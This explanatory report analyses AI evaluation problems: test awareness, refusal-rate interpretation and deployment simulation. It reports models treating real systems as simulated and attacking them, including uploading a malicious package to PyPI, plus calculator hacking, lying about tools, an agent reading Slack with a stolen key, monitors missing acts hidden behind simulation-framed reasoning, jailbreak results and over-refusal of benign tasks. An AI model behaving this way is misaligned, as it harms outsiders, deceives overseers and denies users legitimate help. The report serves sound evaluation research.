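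After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would hurt real people.

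Mythos 5's arguments for treating the maintainer as simulated were often poor. In 90 percent of its answers, it cited a project file meant for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 12 percent, it cited the date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation, though the date was correct. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found pointed towards a simulation. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm it.

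### Real surroundings, read as a simulation

Anthropic had already found the same behaviour in its own tests. Its September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during capture-the-flag exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open. Mythos 5 used it to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, apparently all belonging to security firms that scan new packages.

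In its first account, in July, Anthropic blamed these incidents mainly on the faulty set-up, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. By September it had concluded that this description was biased. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output from the run, one piece at a time, and they judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly interpreted about 1 percent as real.

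That gap exaggerates the bias to some extent, because Mythos 5 had been told in the original run that it was offline, and the separate copies had not. Being told this is a fair reason to doubt a single sign of the real internet. A more informative experiment varied the evidence and measured what Mythos 5 did. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, stronger signs that the setting was real raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent. It went ahead with the upload about 45 percent of the time regardless.

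A plain statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays when it came right before the next action, but in only 40 percent when the model had taken three turns since reading it. Anthropic suspects that a model's own recent activity outweighs an earlier instruction.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake, accepting that its target was a real company but assuming that the exercise's organisers had arranged access. The model touched the company's systems almost as often after a record was added showing that the business was long established (67 percent, down from 69). A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23 percent, and most of the remaining access was harmless browsing. Evaluators therefore need to know whether a model thinks it has permission,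 as well as whether it thinks its surroundings are real.

### Why the newer models' scores are hard to read

Both organisations then built simulated versions of these incidents and tested newer models in them. UK AISI used 100 varied scenarios and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful act, a broader category that includes faking an identity.

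| | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, malicious code delivered | 60% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Anthropic, any severely harmful act | 82% | 31% | 33% |

The newer models did much better in both. The possibility of an alignment test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2 percent of UK AISI's runs. It came up much more often in the reasoning of the newer Anthropic models, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the fall in attacks to better alignment.

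Suppose Mythos 5.1 attacks as often as Mythos 5 when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. By the formula at the start of this section, it would have to recognise 99.5 percent of the runs as tests to bring the rate down from 60 to 0.3 percent. If it recognised only 90 percent, its attack rate in the other runs would be 3 percent, a twentieth of Mythos 5's rate. So its conduct has probably improved somewhat, unless it recognised almost every test.

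A model could work through most of a run without suspicion and recognise the test only when the temptation to attack an outsider appears, because that temptation is itself a strong clue to the test's purpose. Its reasoning might not show this recognition. If the newer models suspect a trap in every such temptation, including real ones, that suspicion may also make them behave well in real use. UK AISI's test cannot distinguish such models from ones that can tell a fake temptation from a real one.

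Anthropic's 31 and 33 percent may be too high as a guide to real conduct, while UK AISI's 1 and 0.3 percent may be too low. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only in runs where they had correctly said that the environment was simulated, and a model may do things to an imaginary company that it would not do to a real one. Anthropic's automated tester also tried to draw out bad behavior, which would raise the rates further.

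A model can recognise a test by concluding that nobody in it is real or that somebody is judging its conduct, and these two beliefs can move the same score in opposite directions. An evaluator who records only whether a model mentioned a test will mix the two together. In UK AISI's scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32 percent of runs, and in 89 percent it stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting back were fabricated. Its true tendency to attack is hard to infer from these figures, although the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

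Differences in ability also complicate the comparison. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but when it held back, its reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles, such as difficulty opening an account. Opus 5 mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. GPT-5.5's score of zero may therefore rise once attacks become easier to carry out. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, scored 7 percent.

### What evaluators do about it

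UK AISI now recommends that evaluators treat harmful acts in a test as important evidence even if the model said the test was a simulation, mainly because the models in the incidents said this and were wrong. OpenAI has also found such remarks in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic. The recommendation stops a developer from dismissing a bad score, but it does not address a good score from a model that recognised the test.

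Evaluators who get a good score have begun to report any signs that the model recognised the test, and they sometimes withhold a conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because it so often said it was in a simulation. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw so much awareness of testing in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

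Another response is to reword the test. METR, another independent evaluator, found that Opus 4.6 pretended to be aligned on paraphrased versions of some published test prompts but not on the originals. METR took this as a sign that training had fitted the model to those prompts. Paraphrasing takes little work, and a difference in behaviour between the two versions is a useful warning, but a model that recognises both as tests will behave the same way on each.

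Evaluators can also make tests more realistic, but this has proved difficult for long tasks with working tools. *Updates on AISI's work* describes an agent that UK AISI placed in a sealed environment, with measures meant to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. The surest way to make a test look real is to connect it to the real internet, but UK AISI no longer does that as standard in its hacking tests.

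All of these methods rely to some degree on what models write while they work. Anthropic tried one of its monitors on the PyPI run, and it flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the written reasoning presented everything as a simulation. Given the actions without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. The UK AI Security Institute has warned that visible reasoning is becoming a less complete check on what frontier models are doing.

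## What does a change in the refusal rate mean?

Developers can count refusals in live use as well as in tests. The live refusal rate adds refusals of dangerous requests, which are successes, to refusals of benign ones, which are mistakes:

refusal rate = (harmful share × share of harmful requests refused) + (benign share × share of benign requests refused)

In this example, both the traffic mix and the model's behaviour change from one month to the next.

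| | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of requests | 2% | 4% |
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 70% |
| Benign requests refused | 1% | 0.5% |
| Overall refusal rate | 2.78% | 3.28% |
| Harmful requests answered, as a share of all requests | 0.2% | 1.2% |

The refusal rate rose even though the model's safeguards weakened. The model is now more likely to answer requests of both kinds, and it answers six times as many harmful ones for the same amount of use. If only the mix of requests had changed, the refusal rate would have reached 4.56 percent. It rose by less than that because the model also became less likely to refuse.

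A wave of harmful requests raises both the refusal rate and the harm done, whereas a stricter model raises the refusal rate but reduces the harm. A rising refusal rate can therefore accompany more harm or less, depending on which shock is larger.

When harmful requests are very rare, the live refusal rate mostly measures mistaken refusals. Suppose 0.1 percent of requests are harmful, and the model refuses 90 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. The overall rate is 1.09 percent, and more than nine in ten refusals are mistakes. If the safeguards failed and the model answered every harmful request, the rate would fall only to 1.00 percent. An ordinary change in what people ask about could easily hide a drop that small.

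### Separate tests for harmful and benign requests

Developers usually separate the two kinds of refusal by testing a model on two fixed sets of requests. One contains requests the model should refuse. The other contains harmless requests that touch on sensitive topics, and refusing these is called over-refusal. A surge of harmful requests in live use doesn't change the model's refusal rate on either set.

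Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card*, from August 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded safely to 98.76 percent of the harmful set, up from 97.27 percent for Opus 4. Opus 4.1 wrongly refused 0.08 percent of benign requests, against 0.05 percent for Opus 4, a difference well within the margin of error. Opus 4.1 was therefore safer on the harmful requests without being noticeably less useful on the benign ones.

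Harm rose along with refusals in the opening example, but scores for Claude Mythos Preview suggest that it can also rise as refusals fall. *Section 8*, a summary of part of that model's system card, puts its over-refusal rate at 0.06 percent, against 0.71 percent for Opus 4.6. The model's rate of safe responses to harmful requests was 97.84 percent, against 99.27 percent for Opus 4.6. If 2 percent of live requests were harmful, and every safe response to one were a refusal, these scores would imply overall refusal rates of 2.7 percent for Opus 4.6 and 2.0 percent for Mythos Preview. Nearly all of the drop would come from fewer refusals of harmless requests, yet harmful answers would roughly triple, from about 1.5 to 4.3 per 10,000 requests.

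Changes in both scores can also raise the overall refusal rate. On coding tests related to hacking, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more benign ones. A single refusal rate would have shown a large rise without showing how much of it was an improvement.

Fixed test sets also have a weakness, because they don't change when real requests do. Mythos Preview's average failure rate on the test set was only 2.2 percent, but it failed more than 25 percent of the time on requests about illegal and controlled substances. Opus 4.6 failed less than 5 percent of the time in that category, which accounted for almost all of the gap between the two models. If a fifth of real harmful requests concerned drugs, Mythos Preview's failures on that topic alone would exceed 5 percent of all harmful requests.

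The wording of a request can affect refusals more than its topic does. *DeflectBench* (2026) asked four models to write fallacious arguments about 80 claims, and varied how it framed the task. Average refusal rates for the claims ranged only from 19 to 30 percent, but framing made a larger difference. The Claude model refused 38 percent of plain requests and the GPT model refused 33 percent, while all four models refused almost none of the requests framed as coaching. With an implicit, neutral wording, the Claude model's refusal rate rose to 68 percent and the GPT model's fell to 2 percent. If users start wording their requests differently, the live refusal rate can therefore change sharply while scores on a fixed test stay the same.

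### When partial answers replace refusals

OpenAI changed the meaning of its refusal figures in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. It had trained earlier models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain why the company stopped training models this way. They asked an older model, o3, two questions that sought the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. The refusal did little for safety, because a user could get the same information with the first wording.

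The replacement, which OpenAI calls safe-completion training, judges the reply instead of the request. During training, each reply earns a reward:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A full answer that breaks the safety policy badly might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general answer that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. So the model learns to give partial answers where the policy allows them, and to offer alternatives when it has to refuse.

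Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. In the most controlled comparison, they trained two versions of a model that differed only in the method of safety training. The new method improved safety on ambiguous requests and left it about the same on clearly malicious ones. On malicious requests, the average helpfulness of the safe replies rose by more than a point on a four-point scale, where a bare refusal scores 1. This means more useful replies had replaced many of the bare refusals. An official who counted only bare refusals would have seen a steep fall and could easily have mistaken it for weaker safeguards.

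OpenAI evaluated its own method, mostly with its own automated graders. But human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy also rated the new version about as safe as the old one and more helpful. They judged 90 percent of the new version's replies safe, compared with 87 percent of the old version's.

GPT-5's failures were also less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 43 percent of o3's unsafe replies posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 15 percent for GPT-5. The two models differ in much besides safety training, so the method may not explain the whole difference. A refusal rate doesn't capture severity, because it gives harmless and dangerous failures the same weight.

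It is not always obvious which replies count as refusals. When asked the engineering version of the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 apologized and declined to give the details, then pointed to safety standards and offered a generic template for the calculation. A program that searches for apologies would count this as a refusal, but one that searches for useful content might not. OpenAI's refusal rates before and after the change are comparable only if the same rule classifies both sets of replies. Other developers face the same problem, since *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives.

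Small details of training can also change how often a model refuses. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on responses to 256 harmful requests and added a stock refusal sentence only to the roughly 51 that contained a particular keyword. The models then became less willing to answer harmless requests containing that keyword. Opening every response with "Thank you for asking!" also led to more mistaken refusals than giving the reasons alone. So over-refusal can rise because of a phrase in the training data, even if the harmful requests that the developer wants the model to recognise haven't changed.

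### When a filter steps in first

Some requests never reach the model the user chose. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic (2026) gave Fable 5 extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. When Fable 5's biology filter is triggered, the system switches to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The user may still get a good answer, so whether a fallback counts as a refusal depends on how refusal is defined.

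Outside testers scored refusals differently. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8 percent of its tasks and scored the substitute's answers as if they were Fable 5's. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one including the substitute's answers and one treating every refusal as a failure. Anthropic reported that more than 95 percent of sessions had no fallback, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The two rates do not conflict, because most of the fallbacks Artificial Analysis saw were on science questions, which few ordinary sessions are likely to involve.

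In August 2026 Anthropic updated the biology filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent in testing and that users would see far fewer on everyday health questions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported a further change in September that could cut cybersecurity interventions by about 60 percent per session for some users. Developers had complained about the interruptions.

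The size of such a fall does not show whether the filter still catches dangerous requests. Suppose the old filter stopped 1,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous, and the new one stops 150 of the same requests. Those 150 could include all 100 dangerous requests or only 50 of them. Finding out requires testing the filter on requests already known to be dangerous.

A filter can also reduce what a model does without a visible refusal. At first, Fable 5's safeguards against some work on developing advanced AI models were invisible to users. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised and decided to make them visible. A user who counted refusals would have seen an increase after that change, even if the safeguards restricted the same requests as before.

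Finally, refusals may rise because a developer is more careful with a more capable model. Anthropic set a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because it was better at hacking, and accepted that the filters would block some benign work. The filters still made fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch. A rise in refusals after such a release may mean that the developer has responded to a new danger, but it is weak evidence of whether the response is sufficient.

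### Refusing is different from doing no harm

An agent's refusal rate can be unrelated to how much harm it does. AgentHarm measures both. Its refusal rate is the share of tasks in which the agent declines at any point, even after using its tools. Its harm score, from 0 to 100 percent, is how much of the harmful task the agent completed, as judged by another language model. An agent that agrees to help but does the job badly has a low refusal rate and a low harm score. An agent that sends nine threatening messages and declines to send the tenth counts as having refused, although it may have done most of the harm.

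*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) ran recent models on 176 AgentHarm tasks, then repeated the harmful ones with a short jailbreak at the start of the prompt.

| | Refusals, plain | Refusals, jailbreak | Harm score, plain | Harm score, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48.9% | 56.8% | 10.1% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 47.7% | 0.0% | 38.9% | 85.3% |
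| GPT-5 mini | 44.3% | 70.5% | 16.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 44.9% | 23.3% | 22.8% |

Without the jailbreak, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek 3.2 refused almost equally often, but DeepSeek's harm score was nearly four times as high. The jailbreak raised GPT-5.2's refusal rate by 8 percentage points, yet also more than doubled its harm score. If its refused runs did no harm, its average harm score on the runs it didn't refuse must have risen from about 20 to 55 percent. Alternatively, it may have refused more often after doing part of the damage. For DeepSeek 3.2 and GPT-5 mini, harm moved in the opposite direction to refusals, as one would expect. Gemini 3 Pro refused much less often under the jailbreak but did no more harm.

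AgentHarm pairs its harmful tasks with benign ones of similar difficulty, and models refuse these benign tasks far more often than the benign requests in chat tests. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8 percent of them. That figure is hardly comparable with the fractions of a percent in Anthropic's system cards, because AgentHarm's benign tasks were designed to resemble harmful ones. An over-refusal rate depends heavily on how similar the benign requests are to harmful ones.

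The refusal rate also depends on what the model knows about the user. Yildirim added a few sentences in which the user mentioned an office job and some hobbies, and Opus 4.5's refusals of benign tasks rose to 38.1 percent. When the user also mentioned a mental health condition, refusals reached 46.0 percent. A company that lets its assistant remember personal details could therefore see more refusals without any change in the model or in what people ask of it.

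*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) reports how GPT-5's behavior changed when only its instructions and tools were changed. As a plain agent, GPT-5 refused none of the harmful AgentHarm tasks. With a safety prompt and a refusal tool, it refused 91 percent of them. Its harm score fell only from 11 to 6 percent, because it had already been completing little of the harmful work. It also began to refuse 24 percent of the benign tasks. An official who looked only at the refusal rate would greatly overestimate how much harm the change had prevented.

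Leaving out the refused tasks doesn't solve the problem. GPT-5's harm score on the tasks it did not refuse rose from 11 to 57 percent, although its total harm fell. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 carried out most of the few remaining tasks because it did not recognise them as harmful.

They also trained Phi-4, an open-weight model that initially refused 43 percent of benign tasks. Training cut that to 19 percent, but refusals of harmful tasks also fell, from 94 to 88 percent, and the harm score rose from 6 to 9 percent. A company might reasonably accept that trade-off for an office assistant and reject it for an agent with access to bank accounts. The harm figures come from a single training run, and repeated runs of another model varied by more than 3 percentage points, so the loss of safety is less certain than the gain in usefulness.

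### Test-like wording

Refusal rates measured in tests may also differ from live ones because test questions are unusual. Jonnalagadda (2026) collected 32,170 responses to study this in *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*, an independent draft report posted on a forum for criticism.

One experiment used 200 prompts that Apollo Research had labelled, half as test questions and half as real use. All six models refused the test questions more often than the real-use prompts, by 7.5 to 13 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant for five of them. With an ordinary system prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 18 percent of the test questions and 2 percent of the real-use prompts.

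The models may have recognised the tests, but the topic and format of the questions could also explain this result. Jonnalagadda acknowledges that the design cannot separate the two explanations. Under either one, a refusal rate measured on test questions is likely to be higher than the live rate.

Jonnalagadda also added a note to the prompt saying that this was an evaluation. Averaged over the 200 prompts, the note changed no model's refusal rate by more than 1.5 points. But on a separate set of 297 test prompts about alignment, it lowered Opus 4.7's refusal rate by 6.7 points and raised Qwen3-235B's by 5.4 points. The other four models, which Jonnalagadda tested on only 100 such prompts, showed no clear change. The note also said that researchers would compare the answers with behaviour in real use, which Opus 4.7 may have taken as a cue to answer normally. The kind of test may also matter,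 since *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that remarks about safety tests raised refusals slightly, while remarks about capability tests had no detectable effect.

An average across models would have hidden both shifts. An evaluator therefore cannot correct every model's refusal rate by the same amount, or even in the same direction.

### Which refusal figure to use

Each figure is informative under some shocks and misleading or blind under others.

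| What changes | Live refusal rate | Refusals on fixed test sets | AgentHarm's harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | Rises as harm rises | No change | No change |
| Weaker safeguards | Falls as harm rises | Fall on the harmful set | Rises |
| Fewer mistaken refusals | Falls without added harm | Fall on the benign set | No change |
| New ways of wording requests | May rise or fall | No change | No change |
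| Partial answers in place of refusals | Falls, though harm may fall too | Fall, though safety may improve | Changes only if the agent does more or less harm |
| A more capable model | May not change | May not change | Can rise |
| A model that recognises tests | No change | May rise or fall | May rise or fall |

The live refusal rate is a reasonable warning of a surge in misuse while the model and its filters stay the same. After an update, the two test sets are better indicators if graders judge the content of the replies and the test requests still resemble real ones. For agents, the harm score matters more than the live rate or the test sets, because a more capable agent can do more damage without refusing less often.

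In the opening example, the figure that rose with the harm was the share of all requests that were harmful and got an answer. A developer can estimate this share by having people judge a random sample of live requests and replies. A sample of 5,000 would contain about 10 such answers in the first month and 60 in the second, a difference too large to be due to chance. If only one request in 10,000 were harmful and answered, a sample of that size would probably contain none.

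## How can a change in the model be told apart from a change in its use?

Suppose 20 of every 100,000 replies from a chatbot break its developer's rules. The developer releases a new version, and a month later the rate is 30. The new version may behave worse, or people may have started asking for different things. Four figures would settle it:

| Rule-breaking replies per 100,000 | Conversations from before the release | Conversations from after the release |
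|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 60 |
| New model | 10 | 30 |

The new model breaks the rules half as often as the old one on both sets of conversations. The live rate still rose from 20 to 30 because the later conversations are three times as likely to draw a bad reply from either model. An official who saw only those two live figures would wrongly blame the new model.

Vishwarupe and colleagues write the behaviour of a deployed system as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the software and instructions around it, and C is the setting, including who uses it and for what. If all three change at once, B alone is not enough to tell which one was responsible. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes deployment simulation, the clearest published attempt to change M while holding S and C fixed.

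### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations and removes details that could identify the users. It then replaces the old model's last reply in each conversation with one written by the new model. Another model grades the new replies, and the share that misbehave becomes the forecast for the new model's rate of misbehavior after release. Once the model is released, the developer checks the forecast by grading a sample of real replies in the same way. This method supplies the 10 in the table above, which live monitoring can never measure.

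OpenAI's researchers applied the method to about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the rest are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a search. All are uncommon. In live use, GPT-5.4's rates ranged from about 2 to 320 per 100,000 replies.

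The method can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. GPT-5.1 sometimes did arithmetic with its web browser while acting as if it had run a search, which the researchers call calculator hacking. They later found that an automated audit of the simulated replies would have caught this before release. Because this was established in hindsight and calculator hacking was fairly common, it is only mild evidence that an audit would catch the next unexpected misbehaviour.

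### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's usual pre-release test uses adversarial prompts, which are conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly. Nine kinds of disallowed content were scored with both these prompts and the simulation across three releases, which gives 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the live rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of these (92 percent) and the adversarial prompts in 7 (54 percent). Over all 27, the simulation was right 20 times and the prompts 16.

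Three of the adversarial prompts' six failures concerned extremism. Every model scored a perfect zero there, so the test predicted no change. This made it useless in those cases, but it did not predict a change in the wrong direction. Without those three cases, the simulation's lead is much narrower, at 9 out of 10 to 7 out of 10.

For help with violent wrongdoing, results on the adversarial prompts and in live traffic moved in opposite directions between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The failure rate on the adversarial prompts rose from 1.8 to 4.1 percent, while the live rate fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000. The simulation correctly predicted a fall. Perhaps GPT-5.1 was worse on the hardest requests and better on the ordinary ones that make up most live traffic. At the next release, the simulation got the direction wrong for disallowed sexual content. It predicted a fall, but the live rate rose from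 53 to 89 per 100,000.

A tougher rival is the assumption that nothing will change, so that the new model's rates equal the old model's. The researchers registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 in order to test the simulation against this assumption, and found no overall gain. Four categories show why:

| Per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
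| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast for lying about tools was superb, and the forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21.

The scoring rule gives a forecast credit for the probability it assigned to what happened. If a rare behaviour has a true rate of q, a forecast of p costs roughly this much more than a perfect one:

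q × ln(q/p) − q + p

Forecasting half the true rate, q, incurs a penalty of about 0.19q, so the same proportional error is penalised 100 times as heavily at a rate of 300 as at a rate of 3, and common behaviours dominate the total. The simulation's large gain on lying about tools almost exactly cancelled its large loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. A developer who cares more about rare and serious categories could reasonably give those more weight.

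The simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of the 10 categories whose live rates moved by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 10 that moved less. OpenAI stresses the large movements because they matter most to a decision about release, but nobody knows beforehand which rates will move. The GPT-5.4 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's live rates by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the live rate moved in the predicted direction in five of those eight.

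The registration was also a little untidy. The researchers filed forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and replaced them on 20 April with forecasts from an improved simulation. GPT-5.4 was in use by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the live results. After looking at them, the team found that someone had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 268, which made the no-change assumption seem worse than it was. Correcting this turned the simulation's small, statistically insignificant lead over that assumption into a small deficit. The simulation still beat the adversarial-prompt estimates after they too were corrected (p = 0.047), but the researchers no longer count this as a confirmed prediction.

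### Changed conversations and unfaithful simulation

A forecast can be wrong because users changed what they asked, or because the simulation did not reproduce how the model really behaves. The researchers separated the two by running the simulation again with the new model, on conversations from its own deployment. Suppose the forecast is 10, the second run gives 15, and the live rate is 30. The step from 10 to 15 reflects the change in use, because only the conversations differ between the two runs. The step from 15 to 30 reflects the simulation's failure to reproduce the model's behavior, because the conversations now match those in deployment. The two errors, factors of 1.5 and 2, multiply to give the total error, a factor of 3.

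The median forecast in the study was off by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI found that much of the error, especially the largest errors, came from unfaithful simulation. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies through a different system from the one that serves users, a problem they have since fixed. The finding is encouraging for the method because engineers can repair a simulation more easily than they can predict what people will ask next month.

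Simulation error matters less if the developer simulates both models and compares the results. Simulations gave harassment rates of 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, which predicted almost no change. GPT-5.2's live rate was 56, so the simulation was understating harassment, and comparing that live rate with the GPT-5.4 forecast would have suggested a fall of a third. The live rate then rose slightly, to 63. Comparing simulations works as long as they distort both models to a similar degree.

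By July this had become routine. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares simulated replies from GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and predicts about the same amount of disallowed content overall. The main exception is sexual content, which it predicts will rise from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies, while bad replies on mental health fall from 0.03 to 0.02 percent. OpenAI used a significance threshold that would flag one in ten unchanged categories by chance, so one of these two changes could easily be noise. The median error from unfaithful simulation had fallen to a factor of 1.2. But OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, which makes those forecasts much less useful.

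Live rates also drift when no new model has come out. The researchers compared the weekly variation in rates during each of three models' deployments with the differences between successive models. At the median, rates varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. The differences between models were greater only among the largest movements, roughly the top quarter. If a live rate rises by a third after a release, an official therefore has little reason to blame the new model, but a fivefold rise would be stronger evidence.

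The researchers caution that OpenAI can update a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation, while the model is in use. Some of the variation within a deployment may come from these changes by the company, the S in the formula, and not from users. Weekly readings of rare behaviour also vary by chance, because a rate of 5 per 100,000 produces only two or three cases in 50,000 conversations.

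### Whether the model can tell

Conversations that began with real users should be hard to recognise as tests. The researchers asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each complete transcript came from real use or a test. It labelled between 98.9 and 100 percent of traditional test runs as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations and about 5.1 percent of simulated ones. The traditional tests often contained crude clues, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mislabelled seem to have come from people trying out the model or doing homework.

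The copy had been told to look for a test, so these figures show whether clues were present. A model working on a task may overlook them. Unprompted mentions of a test were much rarer. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 0.018 percent of real conversations and in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of runs in two groups of traditional alignment tests. The simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

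Agents are harder to simulate, because a coding session may involve hundreds of commands that read or change files, websites and databases. Running an unreleased model on the real systems could cause the damage that the developer wants to forecast, so OpenAI uses another language model to simulate the tools' responses. In a trial on about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions, a judging model compared a real ending with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated ending 11.6 percent of the time. OpenAI then gave the simulating model the original session, a matching copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would produce.

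### The same 54,000 tasks for two models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind for agents. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each continued the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, meaning something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's. In one of the 34, an employee had asked for help with duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The difference between the two counts was 39, while chance would typically produce a difference of about 10. Differences in what employees asked for cannot explain the gap either, because both models had the same tasks.

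Evaluation awareness might explain some of the difference. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of the runs and Sol's in 2.8 percent, compared with 0.76 percent in the original sessions, which came from several models. So the simulation was less convincing here than it had been for chat. When OpenAI dropped every task in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had 57 percent fewer severe flags. This is somewhat reassuring, but the remaining tasks could include tests that Astra recognised without mentioning it.

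Running two models on identical tasks holds use constant, but detection can still change. The monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found in separate tests that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's. Some of the fall from 73 to 34 may therefore be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. I still expect most of the improvement to be real, because many severe acts, such as deleting data or switching off a monitoring system, are visible in the actions themselves.

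### What a replay leaves out

Developers can learn little about rare disasters by replaying old conversations. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The researchers suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimate, but this helps only if the developer can guess which conversations are risky.

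Old conversations also contain few requests that make sense only with a new tool. If a developer lets a chatbot make payments, last month's conversations include almost no attempts to misuse that ability. World events and the school calendar also change the mix of requests. Using the most recent conversations reduces the problem, but they still don't include requests that nobody has made yet.

The method replaces only one reply at a time, and the user's earlier messages were responses to the old model, so it may miss harm that builds up over many exchanges. GPT-5.4's live rate for encouraging emotional reliance was 32 per 100,000, three times the forecast, and gradual build-up is one possible reason. However, OpenAI found no meaningful improvement when it simulated several turns in early experiments.

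### A split by experiment

Splitting inflation by cause has the same purpose, but economists have to infer the causes from past data because they cannot rerun 2021 without the chip shortage. A developer can replay the same conversations with a different model, and so can separate a change in the model from a change in its use even when both happen at once. Shapiro's method cannot separate supply from demand within a category when both change. The replay's accuracy depends on the simulation and the graders.

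The two causes are also less separate in AI than they appear in the table at the start of this section. A more capable model attracts new users and harder requests, so the release may itself have changed the conversations. An engineer looking for a fault in the model should exclude that effect and look at the fall from 20 to 10. An official asking whether the release led to more harm should include it and also count the conversations.

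### What outsiders can do with public conversations

OpenAI replays conversations only from people who allow it to, and does not share those conversations. Outside researchers can instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to have their conversations published.

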